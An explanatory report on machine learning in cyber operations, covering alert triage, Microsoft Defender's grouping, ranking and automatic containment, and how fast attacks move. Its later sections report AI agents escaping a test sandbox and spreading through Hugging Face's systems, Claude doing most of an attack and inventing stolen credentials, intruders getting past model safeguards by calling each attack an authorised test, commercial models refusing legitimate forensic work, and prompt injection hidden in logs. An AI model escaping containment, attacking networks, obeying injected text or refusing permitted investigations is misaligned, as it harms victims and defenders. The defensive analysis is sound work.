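# Machine learning in cyber operations: faster response, operator error and the risks of automatic action

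## How a cyber response works and where people can err

Cyber operations include defending computer networks against intruders and collecting intelligence from digital communications. Both involve far more data than people can read, so security teams and intelligence agencies use machine learning to pick out suspicious activity, judge how serious it is and sometimes stop it. Machine learning software uses rules it derives from examples instead of rules written by a programmer.

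Supporters of machine learning in cyber operations usually argue that people are too slow for attacks that unfold in minutes, and that people make errors. Testing that argument means asking whether machine learning saves time, how often and why operators (the people who run these systems) err, and what an organisation risks when it lets a machine decide when to act. These questions need separate answers, because software can save an operator an hour of reading without deciding anything, and some operator errors have causes that more speed would not address.

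### One intrusion, step by step

A security operations centre houses the team that watches an organisation's networks and responds to attacks. In July 2024 attackers got past the one at a large US federal agency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped with the response and described it in *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from an Incident Response Engagement*, published in September 2025. The victim agency ran GeoServer, a program for sharing map data, on machines open to the internet. A critical flaw in GeoServer became public on 30 June, and on 11 July attackers used it to run their own commands on one of the agency's servers.

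**Signal.** An attack first appears as a set of events, which software records before any person looks at them. The US standards institute's official guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an "event" as anything observable on a computing asset, such as a login attempt or a software update. It reserves "incident" for an occurrence that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks security rules or threatens to. Without a sensor, there may be no record to examine. The agency's web server had no endpoint protection (a program on each machine that watches for hostile behaviour), and the attackers were running a script there by 14 July. Many organisations learn of an intrusion from someone else. In the 2025 investigations behind Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026),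 the victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases, an outside party reported it in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14%.

**Alert.** When events match a detection rule, the software raises an alert. On 15 July the agency's endpoint software detected Stowaway, a tool for relaying traffic through a compromised machine, on the first GeoServer. Nobody saw the alert, and over the next 16 days the attackers scanned the network and broke into a second GeoServer.

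**Triage.** Analysts next decide which alerts deserve attention. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts close or escalate each alert, tier 2 analysts investigate the escalated alerts, and tier 3 analysts hunt for intruders and examine the traces they leave.

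*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 months of fieldwork in a university's security operations centre, where two researchers worked shifts. It describes a chain of lookups, each of which needs the result of the one before: whether the outside address is malicious, which internal address contacted it, which device held that internal address at the time, and who owns the device. Each system has its own login and query language. Staff spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to another and waiting, and only a small fraction of the time making judgements. Most of the staff were students working 10 to 20 hours a week, so the proportions may differ elsewhere, but fieldwork is a better basis for estimating them than asking people how they think they spend their day.

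Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *SherAgent* that analysts at a large internet company needed 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert, and that hundreds a day called for manual work. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts take 75 hours, or more than nine eight-hour shifts. The 10-to-20-minute range is rough because it comes from a user study with ten practitioners, run by the developers of a tool meant to shorten the job. Alerts also wait in a queue, and Nelson and colleagues recommend ranking incidents by factors such as how critical the asset is and how far the attack has got, rather than handling them in order of arrival.

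**Investigation.** The analyst now tries to establish what happened. For a suspected account takeover, the procedure in *LEGION* (2026), a test for AI investigators, is to check the user's profile, then the user's groups (which show how much a thief could reach), then the sign-in records for two days either side of the alert, and then each internet address. With malicious software, the analyst works backwards from the alert. In a case described by Li and colleagues, the alert fired because a Python program contacted a malicious address. The trail led back to a script, then to a text file under another name, then to an archive that a download tool had fetched. One link was missing from the logs, so tools that follow only recorded steps could not trace the whole chain.

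**Decision and containment.** On 31 July, endpoint software at the federal agency flagged a file on a database server as suspected malware, and more alerts followed as the attackers tried other ways of moving the file. The team contained the server first, then investigated and traced the attack back to the first GeoServer.

Someone with authority has to make that choice, because disconnecting a server also disconnects everyone who depends on it. Some organisations wait so that they can gather evidence by steering the attacker into a sealed-off copy of a system, but Nelson and colleagues warn that the delay can be dangerous because the attacker may reach other machines. Paperwork can also slow a response. The agency's response plan had no procedure for bringing in outside help. The agency could not give CISA remote access to the system that stores its logs, and a change control board had to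 approve the installation of CISA's software. A rehearsal would probably have exposed both obstacles, but the agency had not tested the plan for a long time.

**Recovery.** After containment, staff remove the attackers' software, disable stolen accounts and close the flaw. They then check that the backups are clean and restore systems from them. Nelson and colleagues note that around 2012 teams usually finished response and recovery within a day or two, and that recovery now often takes weeks or months. Staff who rush may miss the attackers' original way in. About 40% of the alerts that Li and colleagues studied recurred heavily, which suggests that nobody had found it. Their sample over-represented cases the company's older system had handled badly, so the share is probably lower across all alerts.

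### The clocks

Security teams measure all this with several clocks, and people who quote them often mix them up.

*Dwell time* is the time an attacker spends inside a network before anyone detects them. Mandiant put the median for 2025 at 14 days. *Breakout time* is the time between an attacker's first access and their first move to another machine. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025. *Mean time to detect* is the average time a team takes to notice an incident. *Mean time to resolution* is the average time from opening an incident to closing it.

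| Date in 2024 | What happened | What the clocks show |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Attackers enter the first GeoServer | Dwell time and breakout time start |
| 14 July | Attackers run a script on the web server | Breakout is over, after three days at most |
| 15 July | Endpoint software raises an alert that nobody sees | Dwell time is still running |
| 31 July | The team notices new alerts and contains the database server | Dwell time stops at 20 days; time to resolution starts |
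| 1 August | The agency contains the wider intrusion | Time to resolution is still running |
| Later | Staff finish recovery and close the incident | Time to resolution stops |

Breakout time measures the attacker's speed, whereas time to resolution measures how long the defender takes to respond after learning of the intrusion. A tool that halved the agency's time to resolution would still have left the attackers undisturbed for the same 20 days, so a vendor who reports faster resolution has not shown earlier detection.

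Teams also define these measures differently. A team that starts its detection clock at first access would record 20 days for this case, while one that starts at the first alert would record 16. The abbreviation MTTR can stand for time to respond, repair, recover or resolve. One very long incident can also distort an average. If nine incidents take a day each and the tenth takes 400 days, the mean is about 41 days and the median is one. Dwell time covers only the intrusions that somebody eventually found.

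### The intelligence operator

Intelligence operators follow a comparable sequence under tighter legal limits. The best publicly documented example is Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners abroad each year. Congress let the section lapse in June 2026, and Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no hurry to act a month later. Collection continued because a court authorises it for a year at a time, and the authorisation remains valid after the law lapses, as *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains.

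The operator first chooses an identifier, such as an email address or a phone number, and records why its user is probably a foreigner outside the United States with information of intelligence value. Once the agency approves the choice, a communications company has to hand over the messages. An operator may later search the stored messages for a name or a number, which lawyers call a query. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, Section 702 required written procedures for how and when agencies could query, a special court had to find those procedures compatible with the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, and the FBI faced extra restrictions because it also enforces the law. Finally, the operator judges whether the results matter and handles details about Americans according to the rules.

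An intruder may stay in a network because a defender made a mistake, and an intelligence operator may mistakenly read the messages of someone the law protects, who will seldom find out.

### Four kinds of operator error

Psychologists who study accidents separate errors by where things went wrong, and the same sorting works for operators.

In a *slip*, the operator intends the right action but performs another. A defender who means to disconnect the machine whose address ends in 51 might type 15 and take the payroll server offline. An intelligence operator might swap two digits of a phone number and collect a stranger's messages. In a *mistake*, the operator does what they intended, but their judgement was wrong. They might assume a thief's sign-in from abroad is an employee on holiday and close the alert. An *omission* is a failure to act, as with the alert of 15 July. In a *departure from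 procedure*, the operator knowingly breaks a rule, often for a practical reason. They might close a familiar type of alert without the required lookups, or search for an American's name without the required approval.

Real cases are hard to sort into operator errors and organisational failures. CISA found that the agency did not observe the alert of 15 July and did not review its alerts continuously. A tired operator may have scrolled past the alert, or nobody may have been on shift that night. Better ranking of alerts might have helped in the first case but not in the second. The gap in the response plan was not a departure from procedure, because there was no procedure to follow. Leaving the second GeoServer unpatched also broke no rule, because the government's deadline for fixing the flaw had not yet passed when the attackers entered the server on 24 July. Any count of operator errors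 therefore depends on whether the person counting assigns such failures to an operator or to the organisation.

### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Machines can also make some errors more likely. *Alert fatigue* is the decline in attention that follows many alerts, most of them false. False alerts are hard to avoid because hostile events are rare. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, 100 of them hostile, and a detector catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about one alert in a hundred is real. The ratio can be far worse. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large security operations centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

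They propose to detect fatigue by three measures: the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge hostile, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. They treat analysts as fatigued when any measure passes a limit the site has chosen. Only the fall in accuracy measures attention, though. An understaffed team could, for example, leave half its alerts undecided even if everyone were attentive.

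*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes how a habit of dismissing alerts can form, using the example of a sailor who watches a submarine's security display. The sailor can fix some alerts, others need a shipyard, and some have been there since the system was installed and never clear. The sailor learns which types are almost always harmless and closes them. Each closure is reasonable, but before long the sailor treats the whole display as background noise. The scenario comes from a design proposal and is not based on measurements of sailors.

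*Automation bias* is the opposite error. It means relying on a machine's advice, or reading too much into a lack of alerts, when the machine isn't accurate enough to justify it. An operator with this bias locks an innocent user's account because the software recommended it, or assumes that a server is safe because it has raised no alerts. The federal agency's web server had no endpoint protection, so there would have been no endpoint alerts even during an attack. A detector with fewer false alerts may well make operators less likely to ignore it, but also more likely to stop checking whether it is right.

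### Who approves the action

How much damage either error can do depends on where the person stands when the system acts. There are three basic arrangements.

*A person approves each action.* The software proposes an action, such as locking an account, and takes it only if an operator agrees. The AI assistant that Banstola and colleagues built was much more limited. It could look things up and draft a report but could not change anything, so a run that went wrong only wasted an investigation.

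*A person supervises and can stop it.* The software acts by itself while an operator watches and can halt or reverse what it does.

*The software acts and finishes before anyone can step in.* People read the record afterwards. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider this kind of automatic containment for tasks such as quarantining malicious software or moving a compromised computer to an isolated network. They also recommend that staff still be able to choose containment actions by hand.

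How much control a person has depends on when they can step in, whatever the organisation's policy calls the arrangement. A supervisor who reads about a two-second lockout ten minutes later can undo it but could not have prevented it. An operator who approves 300 requests a shift without reading them adds a delay and very little judgement. One system can also combine several arrangements. In the submarine design that Conklin and colleagues propose, the software handles some alerts alone and keeps a record, shows the sailor the single riskiest step of others, asks for a full review of a few, and passes the hardest to a team on shore when the submarine has communications. As the sailor gets busier, the software handles more alone. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that this could teach the sailor to approve everything, so they would keep every alert the sailor doesn't see for later audit and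 force a human review from time to time.

Closing an alert belongs in the same scheme, although it looks less drastic than disconnecting a server. If software wrongly closes a true alert and nobody checks, the attacker stays inside, as happened when the federal agency missed an alert.

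## What machine learning does from alert to containment

Software can take over part of each step between the first suspicious event and containment. Microsoft's researchers have published papers on how this works in Defender, a security product that collects records from devices, user accounts, email and cloud services. Microsoft is reporting on its own product, but the papers are unusually detailed, so readers can check some of the claims.

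### Detecting suspicious events

Security tools raise alerts by applying logical rules or by using statistics and machine learning (*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, 2024). A rule might flag ten failed logins in a minute. A *classifier* learns from past events that people have labelled hostile or harmless. It uses a list of measurements of each event, such as how long a connection lasted and how many packets it carried. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of labelled network traffic, one with 83 measurements per event and the other with 47. During training, the classifier adjusts its internal rules until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. It then scores each new event by how much it resembles the hostile examples, and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. It's hard to say how much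 time this saves, because without it nobody would read most of the events.

An *anomaly detector* takes a record of ordinary activity by a user, a machine or a network and scores how far new activity departs from it. It might flag an accountant's laptop that starts connecting to forty servers at night. Because it doesn't need labelled attacks, it helps when past attacks are too rare to learn from. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) combines anomaly detection with risk scoring to find attackers who misuse CrowdStrike's own security product or experiment with ways around it. Such cases are very rare, and the attackers can avoid malware, which detectors often catch, by using legitimate tools.

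Unusual activity is often harmless, though. The accountant's laptop may be running a new backup program. Freitas and Gharib (2026), in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, note that anomaly detectors often produce noisy signals, which take analysts considerable effort to check.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose only ten of a network's million daily events are hostile, and a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises about ten true alerts and a thousand false ones. Roughly one alert in a hundred is real, as in the alert fatigue example, because hostile events and wrong flags are both ten times rarer here. The general formula is:

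share of alerts that are real = (h × d) / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

Here h is the share of events that are hostile, d is the share of hostile events that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless events that it flags. When h is tiny, the share of alerts that are real depends far more on f than on d. Raising d to 100% would barely change it, while cutting f to a tenth of its value would make about one alert in eleven real. Stefan Axelsson formalised this problem for intrusion detection, and two decades later Ndichu and colleagues considered it a main cause of alert fatigue.

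A team can reduce the false alerts by raising the threshold, but will then miss more attacks. The table shows three settings for the same network. The detection rates are invented, and the last column assumes 15 minutes of work per alert.

| Threshold | Hostile events caught, out of 10 | False alerts a day | Hours needed to check every alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10,000 | About 2,500 |
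| Medium | 9.9 on average | 1,000 | About 250 |
| High | 8 | 10 | 4.5 |

Ten analysts working eight hours each can check 320 alerts a day. At the medium threshold about 1,010 arrive, so the backlog grows by almost 700 a day and a true alert may wait for days. At the high threshold the analysts can check every alert soon after it arrives, but two hostile events a day raise no alert. The team's mean time to resolution would probably still improve, because the average doesn't include undetected attacks.

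Automatic containment needs a much stricter threshold. If software disconnected a machine after every alert, it would disconnect about a thousand harmless machines a day at the medium threshold. For 99 out of 100 disconnections to be correct, the detector could make only one false alert every ten days, or about one for every ten million harmless events. That rate is hard to reach with a detector that judges events one at a time, so it makes sense to combine several signals before acting.

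### Grouping alerts into incidents

One intrusion can raise dozens of alerts in different products, and analysts who receive them separately may investigate the same attack several times. *GraphWeaver* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes how Defender groups these alerts. Every few minutes, the software compares alerts from the last 35 minutes with those from the last 72 hours. It links two alerts in the same organisation if they share one of 17 kinds of evidence and occurred close enough together in time. Alerts about the same user account can be up to 24 hours apart, but alerts that share only an internet address can be at most eight hours apart. Each group of connected alerts becomes one incident.

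The software also has to avoid linking too many alerts. Customers write their own detection rules, which produce nearly half of all alerts, and some of these rules fire thousands of times a day. One such rule could pull most of a company's alerts into a single incident. If a detector raises more than 20 alerts a day in an organisation, the software treats it as noisy and does not link its alerts to those of other detectors.

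Little of this is machine learning, since experts set the limits and adjust them after studying the links that the software rejected. Freitas and Gharib report that the method cut the rate of single-alert incidents by 7%, which they say saves customers millions of hours of investigation a year. They also report that 99% of the links are correct, based on customer feedback and a review of thousands of cases. Still, an incident with more links is more likely to contain an error. If each of 50 links had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong link would be about 40%. A wrong link can lead to action against a harmless user or device.

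### Ranking the queue

Grouping still leaves more incidents than many teams can handle. Microsoft's internal measurements found organisations with up to 232 incidents a day, 51% of which nobody ever resolved. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe the formula that Defender uses to put the most urgent first. Its input is a list of each incident's components, such as the detector that fired, the attack technique and whether the incident involves a critical machine. Each component adds points according to its rarity:

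rarity = log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of incidents in the last 30 days of data, and n is the number that contain the component. If N is a million, a component found in 100,000 incidents has a rarity of about 2.3, and one found in 100 incidents has a rarity of about 9.2. Each repetition of a component within an incident adds points, but fewer than the one before. In an incident of average size, a component that appears ten times gets 2.5 times as many points as one that appears once, and the limit is three times as many. Security researchers can also multiply a component's rarity by any number from 0.1 to 2. They mostly use this to reduce the weight of components that are rare but unimportant.

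To test the formula, experts picked the most urgent incidents in the queues of 1,000 organisations without seeing how the software had ranked them. On average, 92.8% of the formula's top ten also appeared in the experts' top ten, compared with 52.1% when the software sorted by severity and 13.7% when it sorted by time. Without the multipliers set by security researchers, the formula's figure fell to 79.3%, so human judgement accounts for much of the result. Security researchers also made the reference rankings, so some of the agreement may reflect opinions they share.

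The software typically updates an incident's priority score within five seconds. Urgent incidents therefore spend less time in the queue, but less urgent ones wait longer, and the investigation itself takes as long as before. An attack that raised no alert doesn't appear in the queue.

### Recommending a verdict and a response

Microsoft's *guided response* uses machine learning trained on analysts' past actions. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes its three outputs. The system recommends a grade for the incident (real attack, false alarm or informational), lists up to five similar incidents from the same organisation, and may suggest containing an account, isolating a device or stopping a virtual machine.

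The software converts the latest alerts into 67 numerical measurements and a few categories, such as the organisation and the detector, then compresses these into about 40 numbers. A *random forest* grades the incident by combining the classifications of many decision trees. Microsoft trains the models every week on grades and actions from its customers' analysts, and runs them on new alerts every 15 minutes. An alert that just misses one run therefore waits about 15 minutes for a recommendation, which is about half the 29-minute average breakout time that CrowdStrike reports.

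In one region, Freitas and Gharib compared the model's grades with those of human analysts:

| Analysts' grade | Model: real attack | Model: informational | Model: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 929 | 170 | 50 |
| Informational | 62 | 4,748 | 45 |
| False alarm | 66 | 221 | 2,869 |

The model graded a real attack as informational or a false alarm in 220 incidents, which the paper calls rare because they make up 2.4% of the total. But most of the 9,160 incidents were not attacks. The model wrongly graded 19% of the 1,149 real attacks, and operators need this figure to estimate how many attacks it would miss.

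The deployed version is more cautious than this test. It shows a grade only when the expected precision (the share of its recommendations that are correct) is at least 90%. At that setting it covers 41% of incidents, and analysts have to grade the rest without its help.

The containment model scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision with the share of cases found. This score overstates the model's ability because the test used only alerts after which an analyst had taken one of the three actions. The model had to predict which action the analyst chose, not whether to act at all. Analysts take no action on most alerts, and deciding when to leave a machine alone is harder. In use, the model covers 62% of cases.

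If analysts at a company routinely dismiss a certain type of alert, a model trained on their decisions may learn to recommend dismissing it, whether or not they were right. Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that some bias arises because analysts don't grade every type of incident.

Good recommendations can speed up the checking of alerts as well as the decision. ContextBuddy, for example, suggests which evidence to look at. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, 13 people who were not security analysts checked alerts 24% faster with it.

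### Agents that investigate

A guided response model sorts incidents into fixed categories. A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can also choose what to look up next and explain a verdict. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as a log search, that it can use repeatedly.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a simple system in which a language model investigates alerts. The model receives an alert that reads only "Suspicious behaviour" and an overview of the network logs. It chooses from a set of prepared searches and may also write one of its own. Ordinary software checks and runs the searches. The model then summarises the results and, in a final step, either gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or requests one more round of searches.

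They tested four small language models, 100 times each, on half an hour of logs from an attack on a web server and half an hour of quiet logs from the same server. With only the alert and the overview, none of the models recognised the attack. With the searches, they recognised it in 81% to 100% of runs. On the quiet logs, the share of correct verdicts ranged from 0% to 89%. The model that scored 100% on the attack answered "uncertain" every time on the quiet logs. An agent like that would save analysts very little time, because most alerts are harmless and it would pass them all on. The runs repeat just two cases, so they show how consistent the models are but not how well they would perform on other attacks. Newer models would probably do better.

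Microsoft runs a much larger agent in Defender, which looks for parts of an attack that existing alerts missed. Freitas and Gharib explain that it begins with the users, devices and addresses in an incident and searches the company's records for related activity. It typically retrieves about 3,500 records and condenses them into a timeline of about 900 entries. It then generates possible explanations, including ordinary administrative work, and searches for evidence for and against each. This search excludes existing alerts so the agent does not treat an earlier alert as proof of an attack. After two rounds, it may raise a new alert with a description, the evidence and advice on what to do.

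An investigation by the agent takes a median of 28 minutes and costs $2.04 in language-model fees. Fetching and condensing the data accounts for 89% of the time, so a faster language model would not help much. The agent can replace a long manual search, but the average criminal group would already be moving to a second machine by the time the investigation finished.

Customers graded only 1,088 of the agent's alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct. The grades came from 208 of the tens of thousands of organisations that use the agent, and customers who grade alerts may not be typical. In a separate test, Freitas and Gharib took ten complex incidents and hid all the alerts from one phase of the attack. With a newer language model, 97% of what the agent reported was correct, but it recovered only 66% of the hidden activity. Its reports are therefore worth investigating, but it misses too much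 for analysts to close an incident because it found nothing.

### Containing an attack without approval

In their guided response paper, Freitas and Gharib argued that fully automatic response needs about 99% confidence, which often makes it impractical. Microsoft now gives that figure for *automatic attack disruption*, a part of Defender that contains attacks without waiting for an operator. It analyzes a whole incident, combining signals from devices, accounts, email and applications, and uses several kinds of model to estimate whether the attack is real and which accounts and machines the attacker controls. It can then disable an account, block it only on protected devices, or cut a device off from everything except the security services. Operators can undo each action.

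The 99% figure is the system's precision, so about one containment decision in a hundred may be wrong, and it does not measure how many attacks the system misses. Microsoft classifies past decisions as right or wrong using expert judgement, correlated signals and the output of machine learning models, so the check isn't fully independent of the kind of software it is checking. Microsoft also runs new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them gradually, which is a stronger safeguard.

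Microsoft gives a timed example from QNET, a direct-selling company. Two detectors raised alerts at 09:23:20, after a user had opened a malicious file. The software took 102 seconds to connect the alerts and select device isolation, 14 seconds to start isolating the device and 12 seconds to finish, a total of 128 seconds. An analyst who needed 10 to 20 minutes for the alert would have been much slower. The count starts at the alerts, however, and Microsoft's timeline puts the opening of the file between 08:30 and 09:22. The example is also a single success that the vendor chose to publicise.

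Simpler designs act on less evidence. *Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2026) connects a classifier directly to the central program that controls a network's traffic, which adds a blocking rule as soon as the classifier labels traffic hostile. The paper presents the classifier as accurate enough to work without supervision, but leaves experiments on large networks for future work. A small rate of false positives would block the most legitimate traffic on those networks. Other researchers train agents by trial and error to defend simulated networks.

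Microsoft also describes a Defender feature called *predictive shielding*, which predicts where an attack will move next and restricts access there in advance. This could save more time than reacting faster, but a wrong prediction restricts access for people whose accounts and machines showed no sign of an intrusion.

### Intelligence work

Intelligence agencies can apply the same methods to the material they collect. A classifier can sort messages by their likely relevance to a question, and machine translation can give an operator a rough version of a message, so linguists can concentrate on the important ones. Search software can find messages about a subject even when the messages don't contain the operator's search terms. An anomaly detector can flag a change in a target's status, such as when the target's phone appears to have entered the United States, where Section 702 no longer allows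 the agency to target its user.

Very little is public about how well these systems work. Agencies keep their targets and methods secret, and outsiders have no table of errors like Microsoft's from which to calculate how many relevant messages a classifier discards. The base-rate problem applies here too. If one message in 100,000 matters, a classifier that wrongly selects 0.1% of the rest will produce about a hundred irrelevant messages for every relevant one, and some of the irrelevant ones may belong to people the law protects. Missed messages are also harder to discover than missed intrusions, because nothing draws attention to an unread message in storage the way a ransom demand can eventually reveal an intruder.

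### How the models fail

A model learns from past data, which no longer resembles a company's activity once the company adopts new software or moves its staff to remote work. Freitas and Gharib warn that new products and detectors can undermine the assumptions of their grouping method and leave related alerts unconnected. A version of the ranking formula without the researchers' multipliers matched 98.9% of the experts' top ten on an older public collection of incidents, but only 79.3% on live queues. Freitas and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the wider mix of detectors that customers now use. They retrain the formula daily, but any component missing from its training data, such as a completely new warning sign, adds nothing to an incident's score until the next training.

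**Attackers disguise their activity.** An intruder who uses the same administrative tools as the IT department produces much the same records. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these intruders but also flag more administrators. Harmless administrative work that resembled an attack was one of the main sources of false alerts from Microsoft's investigating agent. Attackers who know which signals a model relies on most can try to avoid them, or distort the data it learns from. Freitas and colleagues use several kinds of evidence to make this harder, and monitor the data for sudden shifts so they can return to an earlier version of the model.

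**Logs can contain hostile text.** Parts of a log, such as the address in a web request, are written by whoever made the request. A conventional classifier turns this text into measurements, but a language model reads it alongside its instructions and may follow a command that an attacker has hidden there. This is called *prompt injection*. It could cause a false verdict, or a harmful action if the agent has permission to act. Eilertsen and colleagues left the problem for future work. Microsoft's agent filters for injected instructions, restricts the form of its inputs and outputs, and suppresses alerts that lack evidence. These checks make some attacks harder, but a misleading verdict can still have a valid form. Freitas and Gharib themselves list attackers who shape records to confuse language models among the problems that future systems must address. Limiting what the agent can do, as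 Banstola and colleagues did with their assistant, is more dependable.

If software disables every account that seems compromised, an attacker may be able to lock out legitimate users by making their accounts seem compromised. A precision of 99% in normal operation offers little reassurance, because few attackers were trying to cause false alarms when it was measured. Operators can reverse a lockout, but this is much harder if the administrators who would have to do it are locked out too. Organisations can exempt administrators' accounts from automatic action, but these are among the most valuable accounts an intruder could steal. Microsoft allows such exemptions but advises against them because they weaken protection.

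## How fast attacks move and what a delay costs

The claim that people are too slow rests mainly on incident records that security companies publish each year. The figures for 2025 are startling, but they measure different intervals, and some are of little use for judging how long a defender can safely wait.

### The figures for 2025

CrowdStrike reports that breakout time averaged 29 minutes in 2025, but the fastest group reached a second machine in 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. The company describes the average as a 65% increase in speed since 2024, which implies that the average time fell by about 40%, from about 48 minutes.

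Li and colleagues found that an analyst takes 10 to 20 minutes to deal with an alert. If the alert arrived at the same moment as the attacker and an analyst started on it at once, defenders facing the average criminal group would have another 9 to 19 minutes to decide on a response and carry it out. Few alerts are handled that quickly.

Criminals often divide the work of an attack. One group gets into a network, for example through a malicious advertisement, and hands its access to another group that installs ransomware. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the median time between first access and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026).

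The measured hand-off time fell more than a thousandfold in three years, to 22 seconds, because the groups now cooperate differently. Those who break in often install the second group's malware during the initial infection, and no longer need to sell the access on an underground forum. The 22 seconds are therefore closer to the time one program takes to fetch another than to the time a human intruder takes to arrive. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 case in which the second group began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the first infection, then destroyed backups and deployed ransomware. Isolating the infected machine within an hour would probably have prevented both.

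Hand-offs also occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, so the median describes about one case in eleven.

Faster hand-offs make minor alerts more important, because nuisance malware may already have brought in a ransomware group's tools. Kutscher advises teams to treat routine malware alerts as high priority. That is good advice for any single alert, but it is hard to follow in a centre that can't get through its queue of alerts.

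Median dwell time, by contrast, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. It was about nine days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider reported it. For espionage, and for North Koreans who get jobs as IT workers under false identities, it was 122 days. Kutscher notes that spies favour routers and similar devices, which usually can't run endpoint software. Responding faster would do very little about such intrusions. One of the spies' tools stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for only 90.

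### Who collects the figures

CrowdStrike sells software that detects and blocks attacks automatically. In its announcement of the 29-minute average, its head of counter adversary operations says that security teams "must operate faster than the adversary to win". Mandiant sells investigations and advice, and Google sells AI tools for defenders. These companies have a reason to publicise alarming numbers, even if the numbers are accurate.

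A bigger difficulty is that CrowdStrike can time only the intrusions that its software or investigators observe, and an attacker who never reaches a second machine has no breakout time. This can distort the trend. Suppose five groups break out in 10 minutes and five in 50, for an average of 30. If defenders learn to stop all the slow ones on the first machine, the average falls to 10 minutes although no attacker has become faster. This could explain some of the fall since 2024, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

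Mandiant's figures come from organisations that hired it to investigate, usually because something had gone badly wrong. A company that contained an attack in five minutes would seldom need Mandiant. Kutscher bases the figures on more than 500,000 hours of investigation, but that doesn't make the victims typical. Changes from year to year partly reflect changes in who hires Mandiant.

Even so, criminals have probably become faster. Two companies with different customers and different ways of measuring attack times both found a speedup, and pre-installed malware is a plausible explanation. The exact number of minutes is less reliable than the overall trend.

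### Attacks run by AI agents

AI had little to do with most of the break-ins behind these figures. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. The evidence from 2026 is different, though much of it concerns how little human effort an attack now needs rather than speed.

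In an early account, published in November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used the company's Claude coding agent against about 30 targets, and that the agent had done 80 to 90% of the work autonomously. Anthropic found the campaign, attributed it and wrote the report itself, and *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that nobody else corroborated the account. According to ICAEW's *November cyber roundup*, Anthropic did make the embarrassing admission that the model had made up usernames and passwords and had presented public information as stolen secrets. An attacker who has to check for such fabrications loses some of the time the agent saved.

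The same blog post describes a better-documented case. In June 2026 the research group OALABS published full session logs from an amateur in Addis Ababa who had used commercial AI tools to break into at least 14 companies. The instructions were as crude as "recon this", and the intruder told the models that each attack was an authorised security test. The logs are stronger evidence than a company's summary because others can read them. They mainly show that a novice can now carry out attacks that used to require skill.

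According to Google's threat researchers, as reported by SecurityBrief Asia, attackers in the second quarter of 2026 took over a cloud resource and then used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass credential-harvesting campaign in less than six hours. This time can't be compared with a breakout time because it includes designing the campaign, but it means defenders may have only hours between the first sign of a new campaign and its arrival.

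In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, published *Security incident disclosure*, an account of an intrusion into its own systems. According to the disclosure, the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing machines. An autonomous system of AI agents then gained wider control of that machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* reported that the agents were OpenAI's and had escaped from a test environment. The case shows what such agents can do in a live company network, but not how many criminals use them.

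A language model that the defenders used to sort security signals flagged the compromise. Other models then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack. Hugging Face estimates that the reconstruction took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models had first refused to do the analysis because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator's logs from an attacker's requests, so the team had to switch to a model running on its own machines.

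However, the analysis came after the agents had spread, so its speed could not have prevented that. As one of its remedies, the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal calls a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend had delayed its response, a problem an organisation can fix with a duty rota.

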